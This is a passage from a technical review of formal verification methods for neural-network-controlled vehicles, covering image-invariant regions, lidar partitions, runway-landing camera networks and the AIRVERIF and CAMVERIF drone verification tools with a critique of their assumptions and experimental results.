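| All three together | | 2.3 cm | 3.0 cm |

Each vertex alone would allow a band of 14.6 cm, but the triangle allows only a little over 5 cm.

Triangles that stick out of the picture need further conditions, because clipping creates new vertices that slide along the triangle's sides as the camera moves. Habeeb and colleagues require these vertices to stay in their pixels too, but their colours can still change. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, gives a new vertex a colour interpolated from the original ones. On a triangle that fades from red to green, that colour shifts as the vertex slides. The theorem that all images in a region are identical therefore seems to need triangles of a single colour, or one more condition, at the edges of the picture.

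### How vertices cut up the space

Inside an image-invariant region, the neural network always receives the same image and gives the same command. An engineer can run the network once per region and treat it as a black box. A search algorithm can then move the whole region forward in one step, but the number of regions makes this approach difficult.

Every vertex adds its own set of borders. Suppose a scene has 100 vertices, all in view and about 10 m away, and the camera can start anywhere in a 1 cm by 1 cm square facing them. With the 49-pixel camera, about 7 of the vertices have a sideways border inside the square and about 9 have a vertical one, which together cut the square into roughly 80 pieces. With 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, there are about 268 borders in one direction and 202 in the other, which make around 55,000 pieces. Movement towards the scene adds more cuts.

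Some of these cuts are unnecessary because the conditions apply to every vertex in the field of view, even one hidden behind a nearer object. Neighbouring regions can therefore share the same image, which adds work but doesn't invalidate a proof. In their later paper, Habeeb and colleagues concluded that dividing the space this way is intractable for complex scenes.

### Lidar readings change smoothly, up to a point

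Except in special cases such as driving parallel to a wall, lidar readings change with every small movement, so image-invariant regions would be of little use. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, instead looked for regions in which the readings follow a simple formula.

Their robot moves in a two-dimensional space with straight-sided obstacles. Its lidar sends out beams at equal angles all around and always faces the same way, as on a drone that keeps its heading. Take a beam that points along the x-axis and hits a slanted wall described by x = 10 + 0.5y. From a robot at (x, y), the reading is

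r = 10 + 0.5y − x.

Such a function, a constant plus a fixed multiple of each coordinate, is called affine. The formula holds as long as the beam hits this wall. If the wall ends at y = 6 and the next one stands at x = 20, the reading for a robot at x = 2 jumps from 11 to 18 as it passes y = 6. Habeeb and colleagues describe the lidar as a continuous sensor, in contrast to the discrete camera, but a lidar reading can jump in this way whenever a beam passes the end of a wall.

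For each beam direction, the positions from which the beam just touches a given obstacle corner lie on a straight line running backwards from that corner. The algorithm draws this line for every corner and every beam, stopping at the first obstacle. Together with the obstacles' sides, the lines divide the space into regions in which each beam always hits the same side. Sun and colleagues call these regions imaging-adapted partitions and prove that all readings are affine in position inside each one. The proof relies on the fixed heading, because turning the lidar would change the beam angles and put sines and cosines of the heading into the formula.

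| Corners | Beams | Regions | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 111 | 0.02 s |
| 8 | 118 | 17,237 | 5.5 s |
| 12 | 8 | 137 | 0.03 s |
| 12 | 120 | 23,347 | 8.1 s |
| 12 | 298 | 142,487 | 86.6 s |

Sun and colleagues describe the growth in the number of regions as exponential, but their measurements look closer to quadratic. When the number of beams rises from 120 to 298, a factor of 2.5, the number of regions rises by a factor of 6.1. A total of 142,487 regions is also small for a whole workspace, compared with the 55,000 pieces estimated above for the camera in a single square centimetre.

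However, each lidar region still contains infinitely many different scans, so the proof can no longer treat the neural network as a black box. The network consists of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. For a fixed choice of which neurons are on and off, the network is affine too. The lidar, the network and the robot's motion (also linear in this model) then form one system of linear constraints that a solver can check.

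A network with 32 neurons has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, on-off patterns. Only 11 of them could occur in the region the researchers examined, and their solver found these in under three seconds. Larger networks took much longer, especially deep ones. For one region, the solver needed just under four minutes for 202 neurons in a single hidden layer, but about three and a half hours for either 182 neurons in two layers or only 62 neurons in three.

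In the last stage, the method records which regions can lead to which others in one step and uses this record to find the regions that can lead to an obstacle. All starting states in the remaining regions are safe. Sun and colleagues report times for the earlier stages but not a complete safe set for any workspace. In eight sampled regions, finding the patterns of an 80-neuron network took an average of about two minutes per region. At that pace, 142,487 regions would take more than six months on the same computer.

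In 2024, *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* still credited the partitions with making lidar verification more manageable. Verifying the lidar-steered racing car in *Case Study* (2019) first required a similar model, which mapped the car's state to its lidar readings.

### A runway camera rewritten as a neural network

Software for verifying neural networks usually checks whether a network's outputs stay within given bounds when its inputs do. For a camera-driven vehicle, it is natural to set bounds on position, but the network's inputs are pixels. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) solves this problem for a landing aircraft by writing the camera as a neural network and placing it in front of the controller. The combined network takes the aircraft's state as its input, so existing tools can check it.

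The camera sees only the two long edges of a runway, which are 3,000 m long and 40 m apart, and shows them as white lines on black. A pixel is 1 if a line passes through it and 0 if not. The aircraft can move and pitch its nose up or down, but it can't roll or turn.

The camera projection divides by distance, which a ReLU network can't do exactly because it is piecewise affine. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid this problem by replacing the aircraft's position and pitch with the image coordinates of the two ends of a runway edge, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), and a fifth number, ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃. This moves the division from the camera into the equations for the aircraft's motion, much as Koopman linearisation moves a squaring operation to the start of the run.

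The network then tests each pixel. A runway line enters a pixel if it crosses one of the pixel's four sides. It crosses the side from A to B if A and B lie on opposite sides of the line and the two ends of the line lie on opposite sides of AB. Four numbers, one for each of these points, have signs that show which side the point is on. Since the pixel's corners are fixed, each number is a weighted sum of ζ₁ to ζ₅ plus a constant, which one layer of a network can compute. To compare two signs, the next layers use the expression

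|a + b| − |a| − |b|,

which is zero if a and b have the same sign and negative if their signs differ. For 3 and 2 it gives 5 − 5 = 0, and for 3 and −2 it gives 1 − 5 = −4. Two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value, since |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). In total, the camera needs 68 neurons per pixel for each runway line.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that this network produces the same images as the pinhole camera, but the match can't be exact because a ReLU network is continuous and a black-and-white pixel jumps from 0 to 1. Under the paper's formulas, a pixel that the line crosses gets a positive value that shrinks to zero as the line leaves it. A proof about the combined network therefore covers a controller that receives these graded images, but it may not hold for one that receives strictly black-and-white images.

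The experiment used images of 16 by 16 pixels and a constant speed of 25 m/s. The researchers divided the new coordinates into 4,096 boxes. For each box, they computed how far the controller's command could deviate from its value at the centre without letting the aircraft enter a specified unsafe region within 20 steps, or two seconds of flight. A network verifier, PeregriNN, then checked that the command stayed within that limit throughout the box. PeregriNN took 76 seconds per box on average and confirmed that the controller was safe. The published times cover 100 random boxes and the first 500. At this rate, all 4,096 would take about three and a half days.

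The number of neurons in the camera network grows with the number of pixels. At 16 by 16 pixels, the network has about 17,000 neurons for each runway line. At 640 by 480, it would have about 21 million.

### Certifying the position instead of the controller

The 2022 model did not account for noise or for anything in the image except the runway. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, reused its camera network to build a filter that finds the runway in a cluttered image and guarantees a bound on the error in the resulting estimate of the aircraft's state. The earlier work had tried to prove that a controller lands safely.

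The filter divides the possible states into regions. For each region, reachability analysis of the camera network produces a mask of the pixels the runway could occupy from any state in that region. When a new image arrives, the filter applies each mask, erasing everything outside it, and checks whether the remaining lines match an angle and position the runway could have when seen from that region. The region that passes contains the true state. An ordinary neural network then estimates the state from the masked image. If the estimate falls outside the region that passed, the filter uses the region's centre instead.

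The guarantee assumes that nothing else in the scene looks like the runway and that no noise affects the pixels the runway could occupy when viewed from the correct region. The first assumption is risky because real airfields have many long straight lines, such as the painted strip that misled TaxiNet at Grant County. A vehicle standing across the runway's edge would violate the second.

The researchers tested the filter on a model runway 30 cm long, using an event camera, which picks out edges well because its pixels respond to changes in brightness. The images had 640 by 480 pixels. Preparing the masks took about 20 minutes for each of 27 regions, or nine hours in all. These regions covered only 20 cm of height, 20 cm of distance and about 11 degrees of pitch. The paper gives estimation errors for two of the 1,320 recorded images, and both errors were within the guaranteed bound.

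*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) removes several of these restrictions. The camera can rotate about all three axes, and the target can be any known flat-sided shape, such as a road sign or the number painted on a runway. The method uses thousands of boxes, each covering a range of camera positions and angles, and computes in advance where each vertex of the target could appear in the image for each box. It then discards the boxes that don't fit a new image and uses the observed vertices to shrink the rest. The analysis can also account for uncertainty about the camera's focal length and the target's exact shape.

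Ladner and colleagues allow noise in up to a fixed number of pixels, as long as it doesn't erase any along the target's edges. In 138 real images of a slow-moving-vehicle sign, the limit was 1% of all pixels, which they chose by examining their data. The certified range contained the true position and angles in every image. On average, it covered 5.5% of the possible range for the raw images and 1.2% after basic noise removal. Each image took 2 to 3.5 seconds to process, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 20 to 35 m. They expect faster code and graphics processors to reduce this time. The target still has to be clearly visible, and bad weather or spray paint could obscure it.

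### What the models leave out

| Model | Sensor | Rotation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-invariant regions, 2023 | Colour camera | None | None |
| Lidar partitions, 2018 | Lidar in two dimensions | None | None |
| NNLander-VeriF, 2022 | Black-and-white camera | Pitch only | None |
| Runway filter, 2023 | Black-and-white camera | Pitch only | Only away from the runway |
| Certified position, 2026 | Black-and-white camera | All three axes | Limited number of pixels |

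Noise is a fundamental problem for image-invariant regions. A real sensor records slightly different values each time, even when nothing moves, so a position doesn't determine a single image. A proof that assumes identical images doesn't cover a network that reacts to those small differences.

A pinhole camera maps straight lines to straight lines, but real lenses bend them, most visibly near the edge of the picture. With this distortion, the regions would have curved sides, which polyhedra can only approximate.

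In a scene of coloured triangles, each vertex has a fixed colour whatever the weather or time of day. An engineer can repaint the triangles for dusk and repeat the analysis. Shadows are harder to handle because a vehicle's own shadow moves with it, so the image can change even where no vertex crosses a pixel border. Fremont and colleagues traced TaxiNet's erratic behaviour in the afternoon to this kind of shadow.

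Texture can be modelled in principle, but colours blend evenly between vertices, so rough asphalt or the lettering on a sign needs many small triangles, and each new vertex splits the regions further. Habeeb and colleagues suggest using urban reconstruction methods to build triangle models of real test tracks, though more faithful models would have smaller regions.

When a car turns, its camera turns too, and near the centre of a 1,920-pixel image, a turn of about 0.02 degrees moves a vertex by one pixel. Habeeb and colleagues propose assigning the same orientation to every position in a region, which works only if the amount the vehicle turns in a step doesn't depend on its position. Later methods handle camera motion more directly. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds the images from a continuous range of positions and rotations, in scenes made of soft-edged coloured blobs called Gaussian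 splats. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) checks image classifiers against three-dimensional camera motion, using the formula that relates two views of a flat surface. The method exposed previously unreported weaknesses in benchmark networks.

Moving objects add variables to the state. If another car drives through the scene, the image depends on that car's position as well as the camera's, so every region gains at least one dimension. Habeeb and colleagues leave moving objects to future work, so their scenes contain roads and trees but no traffic.

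## How does exploring whole regions of positions find collisions?

All positions in an image-invariant region produce the same image, so a controller gives the same command at every one of them. Habeeb and colleagues used this fact to build AIRVERIF, a tool that moves whole regions of positions through a synthetic scene and checks whether any of them hits an obstacle. It has one algorithm for small scenes, one for larger scenes and one for finding as many collisions as possible.

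### A drone that flies along a road

The researchers tested AIRVERIF on a model of a real drone, a four-rotor Parrot Bebop 2 with an onboard Odroid XU4 computer. The real drone had flown successfully along several roads. Such a small computer runs neural networks slowly. Prakash, Murti and Bhattacharyya (2019), in *Optimizing DNN Architectures for High Speed Autonomous Navigation in GPS Denied Environments*, addressed this problem with sparsified networks, which have many of their connections removed.

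Its camera takes an image about every 33 milliseconds. Each image has 49 by 49 pixels in three colours, or 7,203 numbers. A network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers turns each image into one of three commands: Turn-Left, Go-Straight or Turn-Right.

The model simplifies how the drone responds to each command. Go-Straight moves the drone straight ahead, and the other two commands move it diagonally, 30 degrees to the left or right. The drone doesn't rotate, so its camera always faces down the road. It also stays at the same height and changes direction instantly.

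The paper doesn't give the distance the drone flies between images in the experiments. At 1 m/s and 33 milliseconds per image, it would fly 3.3 cm between images and need almost 290 images to cover the 9.5 m to the target. But when Habeeb and colleagues later analysed the smallest of these scenes with a newer tool, 12 steps covered 10.5 m. If AIRVERIF used the same step, the simulated drone flies about a metre between images, which would be roughly 110 km/h with a real 33-millisecond cycle. The results therefore seem to describe a drone with far fewer chances to correct its course than the real one has at ordinary speeds.

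### CheckSafety: one region, one image, one command

The basic algorithm, CheckSafety, starts with the initial region and works as follows:

1. Z3, a constraint solver, picks any position in the current region.
2. AIRVERIF computes the image-invariant region around that position and keeps the piece that lies inside the current region.
3. It renders the image, runs the network on it once and converts the command into a movement.
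4. It moves the whole piece and checks whether the space the piece sweeps through touches any triangle. If so, it returns "unsafe" and stops.
5. It cuts off any part that has passed the target plane, treats the rest as the new current region and goes back to the first step.

Once a piece has passed the target completely, the algorithm goes back to the last region with unexplored positions and uses Z3 to find one of them. If no unexplored positions remain, it returns "safe".

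In this example, seen from above, a drone starts somewhere on a line 10 mm wide, facing down the road. Z3 picks a position 3 mm from the left end, and the image is the same at every position from 0 to 4 mm. The network's command for this image is Go-Straight, so AIRVERIF moves the 4 mm piece forward by a metre, with nothing in the way.

The trees are now closer, so the image changes at different positions. From 0 to 3.8 mm the network still outputs Go-Straight, but from 3.8 to 4 mm the edge of a branch falls into another pixel and the network outputs Turn-Right. This 0.2 mm piece moves diagonally into a tree trunk. AIRVERIF has found a collision and shown that every start between 3.8 and 4 mm leads to it. A random start on the line has a 2% chance of landing there.

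The swept space contains only points that the drone can pass through, because every position in a piece moves in the same direction by the same distance. CheckSafety therefore produces no spurious counterexamples in this model. Habeeb and colleagues prove that it returns "safe" if and only if every trajectory from the initial region is safe.

### Why the search ends

Part of the reason the algorithm stops is that a region can contain only finitely many pieces. The camera has a fixed number of pixels, so the corners of a finite scene can appear in only finitely many combinations of them.

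The second part is the assumption that every command moves the drone forward by at least some minimum distance. The paper compares the search to a game by the logician Raymond Smullyan, in which a player has a box of numbered balls and may replace any ball with any finite number of lower-numbered balls. The box may get very full, but it must eventually be empty.

In AIRVERIF, each region is a ball, and its number is how many more steps the region could need to reach the target. If the drone flies 1 m per step, even a diagonal step takes it about 87 cm closer, so no path to a target 9.5 m away has more than 11 steps. Each step must cover a minimum distance, because if each could be half as long as the one before, the drone would always get closer but might never arrive.

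A finite search can still take too long to be practical. If every piece split into just five new ones at each step, 11 steps would produce about 49 million pieces.

### Why the network can stay a black box

AIRVERIF needs only the network's output for one image per piece. It doesn't use the network's weights or number of layers, and the controller doesn't have to be a neural network. The lidar method of Sun and colleagues, by contrast, had to analyse the network's individual neurons.

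CheckSafety could also handle a controller that remembers earlier images, although the paper doesn't try this. All positions in a piece have produced the same images since the start, so the controller would still give them the same command.

However, a proof covers only one version of the network. Retraining may change any command, so AIRVERIF has to start again. In the doctoral thesis *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Habeeb looks for ways to carry a proof over to a new version. Habeeb measures how far the outputs of two networks can differ on the same input, and how far the behaviour of the closed loop can differ as a result. The closed-loop experiments used a rocket landing system instead of the camera-driven drone.

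### AbstractCheckSafety: moving similar regions together

Many different images lead to the same command, so AbstractCheckSafety can reduce the number of regions it has to follow. It first finds all the pieces of a region, then groups them by command. With three commands, there are at most three groups, however many pieces there are. The algorithm then replaces each group with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every piece in the group, and moves the hull as a single region.

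The hull can include positions that don't belong to the group. Suppose the drone goes straight if it starts in the outer 2 mm at either end of the 10 mm line, and turns left if it starts in the middle. The hull of the two outer pieces is the whole line. If a thin pole stands directly ahead of the middle, the moving hull hits it, even though a drone starting in the middle would have turned left.

AbstractCheckSafety therefore checks each collision before reporting it. It first moves the pieces of the group separately. In this example neither piece hits the pole, so the collision is spurious and the search continues.

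A collision several steps into the flight is harder to confirm, because a piece may lead to the obstacle but lie where no drone can reach. The algorithm takes the part of the piece that collides and moves it back one step by reversing the earlier command. If that part lands only in a gap that the hull had filled in, this path to the obstacle doesn't exist. If it overlaps a piece where the drone does get that command, the algorithm takes the overlap and goes back another step. The collision is real if the algorithm can trace it back to the initial region in this way.

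With this check, AbstractCheckSafety gives the same exact verdicts as CheckSafety. It must still find every image in a region before forming the groups, and it saves work only when many pieces share a command. A controller that outputs steering angles to several decimal places would rarely give two images the same command, so most groups would contain a single piece.

### What the two algorithms could prove

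Habeeb and colleagues tested both algorithms on 17 scenes of a road with tree-like obstacles. The smallest scene had 16 triangles with 36 edges, and the largest had 286 triangles with 786 edges. The initial region was usually a cube 1 cm wide. They tested one scene with two initial regions, for a total of 18 cases.

CheckSafety had 30 minutes per case and decided nine of them, two as safe and seven as unsafe. AbstractCheckSafety had no time limit and decided all 18. These are the 11 that it proved safe:

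| Edges in the scene | CheckSafety | AbstractCheckSafety |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Safe after 54 s | 2 min 58 s |
| 39 | Safe after 3 min 42 s | 3 min 15 s |
| 66 | Out of time, 86 paths safe | 4 min |
| 100 | Out of time, 24 paths safe | 3 min 45 s |
| 100 | Out of time, 30 paths safe | 5 min 9 s |
| 186 | Out of time, 47 paths safe | 18 min 16 s |
| 310 | Out of time, 42 paths safe | 16 min |
| 313 | Out of time, 38 paths safe | 40 min 9 s |
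| 336 | Out of time, 53 paths safe | 17 min 18 s |
| 636 | Out of time, 15 paths safe | 27 min 38 s |
| 786 (a quarter of the cube) | Out of time, 9 paths safe | 16 min |

The unequal time limits give AbstractCheckSafety a small advantage. It took more than 30 minutes in two cases, the scene with 313 edges and an unsafe case in the largest scene, so it would have decided 16 cases with a 30-minute limit. That is still far more than nine, and grouping clearly helps in all but the smallest scenes.

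The safe paths that CheckSafety found before running out of time are hard to interpret. Each covers a piece of the initial region, but the paper doesn't give the sizes of these pieces, so the 86 paths in the scene with 66 edges could cover nearly all of the cube or hardly any of it.

In the largest scene, Z3 couldn't find all the images visible from the 1 cm cube. Each new piece makes the search harder, because the next position has to lie outside all the pieces found so far, and the researchers stopped any single request after three minutes. An incomplete set of images can still reveal a real collision, but it can't prove safety. The researchers therefore cut the cube into smaller regions and proved that one of them, a quarter of the original cube, was safe. They don't report whether the other three quarters are safe.

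A drone that is ready to take off might be anywhere in a box 10 cm wide, which contains 1,000 of the full cubes. Checking them one after another would take 15 hours in the simplest scene, at 54 seconds per cube, and four weeks at the pace of the scene with 313 edges.

Larger cubes don't solve the problem. In their later paper, Habeeb and colleagues reported that AIRVERIF proved a 1 cm cube safe in about two minutes in a scene with 39 edges, but hung when they enlarged the cube to 3 cm. Their newer tool found a collision from the larger cube, so AIRVERIF had failed to detect an unsafe case.

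Mitra and colleagues likewise say that AIRVERIF's speed remains a challenge. Scenes with tens of thousands of edges required a different way to represent the images.

### FindCollisions: looking first where the drone heads for an obstacle

CheckSafety stops at the first collision, but an engineer needs many different collisions to improve the network. FindCollisions therefore keeps searching after it finds one. It also chooses the order in which it explores the pieces.

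For each piece, the algorithm picks one position p and finds the distances d₁, d₂, ... to the obstacles nearby. It then computes the potential

1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + ...

which grows as the drone approaches an obstacle. The gradient of the potential is an arrow showing the direction in which it grows fastest. Near obstacles pull on this arrow more strongly than distant ones: an obstacle 1 m away counts four times as much as one 2 m away. The priority of the piece is

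cos θ = (u · g) / (|u| |g|)

where u is the movement the network commands, g is the arrow and θ is the angle between them. The value is 1 if the drone is heading exactly along the arrow, 0 if it is flying at right angles to it and −1 if it is flying the opposite way.

Suppose the only obstacle nearby is a tree 2 m ahead and 1 m to the right. The arrow points about 27 degrees to the right. A piece where the network chooses Turn-Right gets a priority of 0.998, one with Go-Straight gets 0.89, and one with Turn-Left gets 0.55. FindCollisions explores the Turn-Right piece first.

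The score covers only the next command. If the network steers the drone right and then left a moment later, the drone may still miss the tree. A poor score only moves a piece later in the queue, so the search can still find any collision in that piece.

### Regions against random starting points

To test whether exploring regions helped, the researchers wrote a simulation that uses the same priorities but explores single positions. It divides the initial region into small cells, picks a random position in each and ranks these positions by cos θ. It then flies the drone from each position in turn until it crashes or reaches the target. Both methods had 30 minutes per scene.

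FindCollisions found at least one collision in each of the seven scenes where the simulation found none. The table also shows how long the two verification algorithms took to find their first collision in the same scenes.

| Edges | CheckSafety, first | AbstractCheckSafety, first | FindCollisions, first | FindCollisions, total in 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 13 s | 50 s | 291 s | 1 |
| 42 | 6 s | 32 s | 27 s | 4 |
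| 51 | 7 s | 50 s | 141 s | 6 |
| 57 | 4 s | 57 s | 88 s | 12 |
| 78 | 334 s | 63 s | 55 s | 7 |
| 171 | 190 s | 170 s | 273 s | 3 |
| 786 | 69 s | Over 2,720 s | 709 s | 3 |

FindCollisions always found a collision on the first path it explored, which Habeeb and colleagues credit to the combination of regions and priorities. Most of this success seems to come from the regions, because CheckSafety has no priorities, yet it found a collision on its first path in five of these scenes and was faster than FindCollisions in six. CheckSafety can move the first piece as soon as it has one image, whereas FindCollisions has to find every image in a region before it can rank the pieces. The ranking saved time only in the scene with 78 edges, where CheckSafety went through 16 paths before it found a collision.

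A random position almost never lands in a sliver a fraction of a millimetre wide. AIRVERIF is more likely to explore such a sliver because it doesn't choose pieces in proportion to their size.

The paper doesn't report the number of simulated flights, so it is unclear how rare the collisions were. In the two scenes where the simulation did find collisions, the first came after one second. If a flight takes about that long, about 1,800 flights fit into 30 minutes. That many random starts without a crash would suggest that fewer than about one in 600 starts leads to a crash. The true share could be just under that limit, which would be alarming, or a million times smaller. Publishing the volume of each colliding piece would have settled the question, and AIRVERIF could compute these volumes because it has the exact shape of each piece.

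Where collisions are common, regions are a waste of time:

| Edges | Simulation, first | Simulation, total | FindCollisions, first | FindCollisions, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 186 | 1 s | 23 | 357 s | 8 |
| 45 | 1 s | 15 | 97 s | 3 |

The totals aren't quite comparable, because the simulation counts single flights that hit an obstacle, while FindCollisions counts whole pieces that touch one, and a piece can contain infinitely many flights. The published algorithm also keeps moving the entire piece after a hit, so only the first collision on each path is certain to be real. A later one may belong to a drone that had already crashed into the first tree.

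An engineer could sensibly begin with a few minutes of simulation and explore regions if that finds no collision. But the experiment doesn't show that exploring regions works better than a good falsifier. The simulation doesn't use earlier results to choose positions, so it doesn't respond to a near miss by trying a neighbouring position. S-TaLiRo does, and Tuncali and colleagues had already used it on a car with a camera, but Habeeb and colleagues didn't run it or any other optimising search on their scenes.

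Such a search might have struggled because the robustness is nearly flat within each piece and jumps at the borders, which leaves little slope for an optimiser to follow. As long as the images stay the same, moving the start by a millimetre moves the whole flight by a millimetre, so the distance to the nearest tree barely changes. When the start crosses into a neighbouring piece and one command changes from Go-Straight to Turn-Right, the rest of the flight can shift sideways by half a metre. Exploring regions could plausibly work better in scenes where collisions are rare, but only a direct comparison could confirm it.

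The researchers intend the collisions to be used to retrain or redesign the network, but they didn't try this. Fremont and colleagues' experiments with TaxiNet suggest that adding the failure images to the training data may not be enough.

### Assumptions, and how to relax them

The drone must make constant forward progress, so it may never hover, stop or fly backwards. A car that stops for a pedestrian breaks this rule, and the paper offers no replacement for it. Limiting the number of steps instead would also make the search finite, but the proof would then cover only that many steps, and a vehicle that stood still throughout would pass as collision-free without ever reaching the target.

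AIRVERIF treats the drone as a point. If the centre of a 30 cm wide drone passes 10 cm from a tree trunk, the drone crashes, but the tool counts the flight as safe. The 11 safe verdicts therefore don't show that a drone of normal size would be safe. Habeeb and colleagues write that the method extends easily to a vehicle with flat sides. This seems right, because the camera images stay the same and the tool would only have to sweep the vehicle's whole shape through the scene instead of a point.

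Unlike the modeled drone, the real one has momentum and can't change direction instantly. For more realistic dynamics, the researchers suggest over-approximating the set of positions after each step, dividing it into image-invariant regions and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. A "safe" verdict would still be a proof, but a collision could be spurious, so the engineer would have to confirm each one with a simulated flight.

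Habeeb and colleagues describe a method only for stationary obstacles. Handling an obstacle on a fixed timetable, such as a barrier that closes after three seconds, might need only modest changes. All regions at the same depth of the search correspond to the same moment, so the tool could render the scene at that moment. A cyclist who may speed up or slow down is much harder to handle, because the cyclist's position adds dimensions to every region, and AIRVERIF already has difficulty with three dimensions.

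## How can scenes with tens of thousands of edges be checked?

AIRVERIF has to find every different image the camera can record from a region, and a detailed scene has too many. Its successor CAMVERIF, which Habeeb and colleagues published in 2024, computes one approximate image for the whole region. The approximation can lead to commands that the network would never give, so CAMVERIF examines a region more closely when one of these commands seems to cause a collision.

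### One image for a whole region

An interval image stores a range of values for the red, green and blue of each pixel. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, a pixel with red from 200 to 210 and no green or blue represents eleven shades of red. The interval image represents every image that can be made by picking one colour from each pixel's range. It has to contain every image seen from the region, and it usually contains many others.

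The most precise method would be to render all the images and record each pixel's lowest and highest values, but this requires the full set of images again. CAMVERIF therefore handles one triangle at a time. It divides the region into image-invariant regions for that triangle alone, renders the triangle once from each of them, and merges the results.

Treating each triangle separately saves work because the borders of different triangles no longer cut across each other. Suppose a scene has 100 triangles, and each has one vertical and one horizontal border that divide the region into four parts, with the triangle looking different from each part. The triangles need 400 small images when treated separately, whereas their combined borders could cut the region into 101 × 101 = 10,201 pieces.

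CAMVERIF then has to combine the triangles, and for this it needs to know which ones are in front. It stores a range of distances for each pixel along with the colours. Habeeb and colleagues illustrate this with a red triangle, a green triangle further away, a white background and a camera with 10 by 10 pixels. From the chosen region, the red triangle has four different images and the green one has two. Two of the pixels come out as follows, with the background counted as infinitely far away:

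| | Pixel (6,3) | Pixel (8,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Red triangle alone | Always red | Red or white |
| Its distance | 10 to 10.5 | 10 to ∞ |
| Green triangle alone | Green or white | Green or white |
| Its distance | 20 to ∞ | 20 to ∞ |
| Combined red value | 255 | 0 to 255 |
| Combined green value | 0 | 0 to 255 |
| Combined blue value | 0 | 0 to 255 |

At pixel (6,3), the red triangle is at most 10.5 away and the green one is at least 20 away, so the red triangle always hides the green one. CAMVERIF drops the green triangle, and the pixel is exactly red. At pixel (8,3), the red triangle is missing from two of the pixel's four images, so it can't be counted on to hide the green one. CAMVERIF keeps both triangles and merges their colours.

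The camera can record only red, green or white at pixel (8,3), but the merged ranges allow all 16.8 million colours, including black and blue. The interval image also includes an impossible colour if a green wall always fills the pixel behind the red triangle. The triangle's own range still includes white, for the camera positions from which the triangle misses the pixel, so white enters the interval image even though the wall hides the background.

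Habeeb and colleagues prove that an interval image never leaves out a real image. However, their published procedure gives each triangle the colour of its first corner, while their renderer blends the colours of all three corners. The proof therefore seems to hold only for triangles of a single colour.

### From pixel ranges to commands

CAMVERIF next has to work out which commands the neural network could give for any picture in the interval image. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron in turn. It is fast but does not account for the fact that the neurons depend on the same pixels.

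Consider a network with one input x, a pixel's brightness rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and two neurons:

a = max(x, 0)
b = max(x + 1, 0)

The score for Turn-Right is b − a, the score for Go-Straight is always 1.5, and the higher score wins. Interval arithmetic gives 0 to 1 for a and 0 to 2 for b, so by these bounds b − a lies between −1 and 2, and Turn-Right might win. But b − a can't reach 2, because b is 2 only at x = 1 and a is 0 only when x is zero or less.

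Linear bounds avoid this mistake by keeping track of x. In this range b is exactly x + 1. The neuron a has a kink at zero, so it isn't a straight line, but it lies between two of them:

αx ≤ a ≤ (x + 1)/2, for any α from 0 to 1.

Subtracting the lower line from b gives b − a ≤ x + 1 − αx. With α = 1, the x cancels and the score can't exceed 1, so Turn-Right never wins. With α = 0, the bound is 2, no better than before. The upper line gives b − a ≥ (x + 1)/2, which is never negative. The linear bounds therefore give the score's exact range, 0 to 1.

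In a network with thousands of neurons, the lines rarely fit this well. CAMVERIF uses alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that adjusts slopes such as α to tighten the bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen neuron switched on and one with it off. The neuron's graph is a straight line in each case, so the bounds get tighter, but each split can double the number of cases.

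For each region, CAMVERIF uses alpha-beta-CROWN to check whether any picture in the interval image makes the network output a given command. If no picture does, CAMVERIF can rule that command out. Otherwise, the picture that produces the command may be one that the camera never records, such as one in which pixel (8,3) is black.

### Moving regions and tracing collisions back

CAMVERIF explores the scene in a loop:

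1. Take a region that hasn't completely passed the target plane and compute its interval image.
2. Use alpha-beta-CROWN to find the possible commands.
3. For each possible command, move the whole region accordingly and check whether the space it sweeps through touches a triangle.
4. If it does, find out whether the collision is real. If so, return "unsafe".
5. Continue with the new regions. When none are left, return "safe".

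Unlike AIRVERIF, it moves the whole region once for every possible command. If some positions in the region lead to Turn-Left and others to Turn-Right, it moves all of them both ways, so a collision it finds may involve a position from which the vehicle would have turned the other way.

Suppose a drone starts somewhere on a line 10 mm wide and the interval image allows both turns. When the line moves to the right, its leftmost 2 mm hit a pole. CAMVERIF computes a new interval image for those 2 mm alone. The smaller region has narrower colour ranges, so fewer commands are likely to remain possible. The collision is real if only Turn-Right remains and spurious if only Turn-Left remains. If both remain, CAMVERIF cuts the 2 mm into smaller parts and repeats the test on each.

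In three dimensions, the parts are small cubes. After a set number of rounds, CAMVERIF stops using interval images for any part that is still undecided and divides that part into image-invariant regions, as AIRVERIF does.

If a collision happens several steps into the flight, CAMVERIF traces it back towards the start, much as AbstractCheckSafety does, but runs the test only at regions where the network could give more than one command. It can skip regions with only one possible command, because every position in them did follow that command. If every region along the path has only one possible command, the collision is real and no further test is needed.

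### What CAMVERIF proved

Habeeb and colleagues tested CAMVERIF on the road-following drone from the AIRVERIF experiments and on a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line on the floor. The robot's camera and motion were similar to the drone's. They trained the robot's network on computer-generated images they labelled by hand. The scenes included two city districts built from OpenStreetMap data. They ran all the tests on a desktop computer with an Intel i7 processor and 64 GB of memory.

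These are the large scenes on which CAMVERIF reached a verdict, and it found all of them safe. AIRVERIF hung on every one. Each region has three branches, one per command.

| Scene | Edges | Distance to target | Regions | Branches ruled out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | 12 | 23 of 36 | 48 min |
| Street | 7,779 | 6.5 m | 44 | 53 of 132 | 3 h 5 min |
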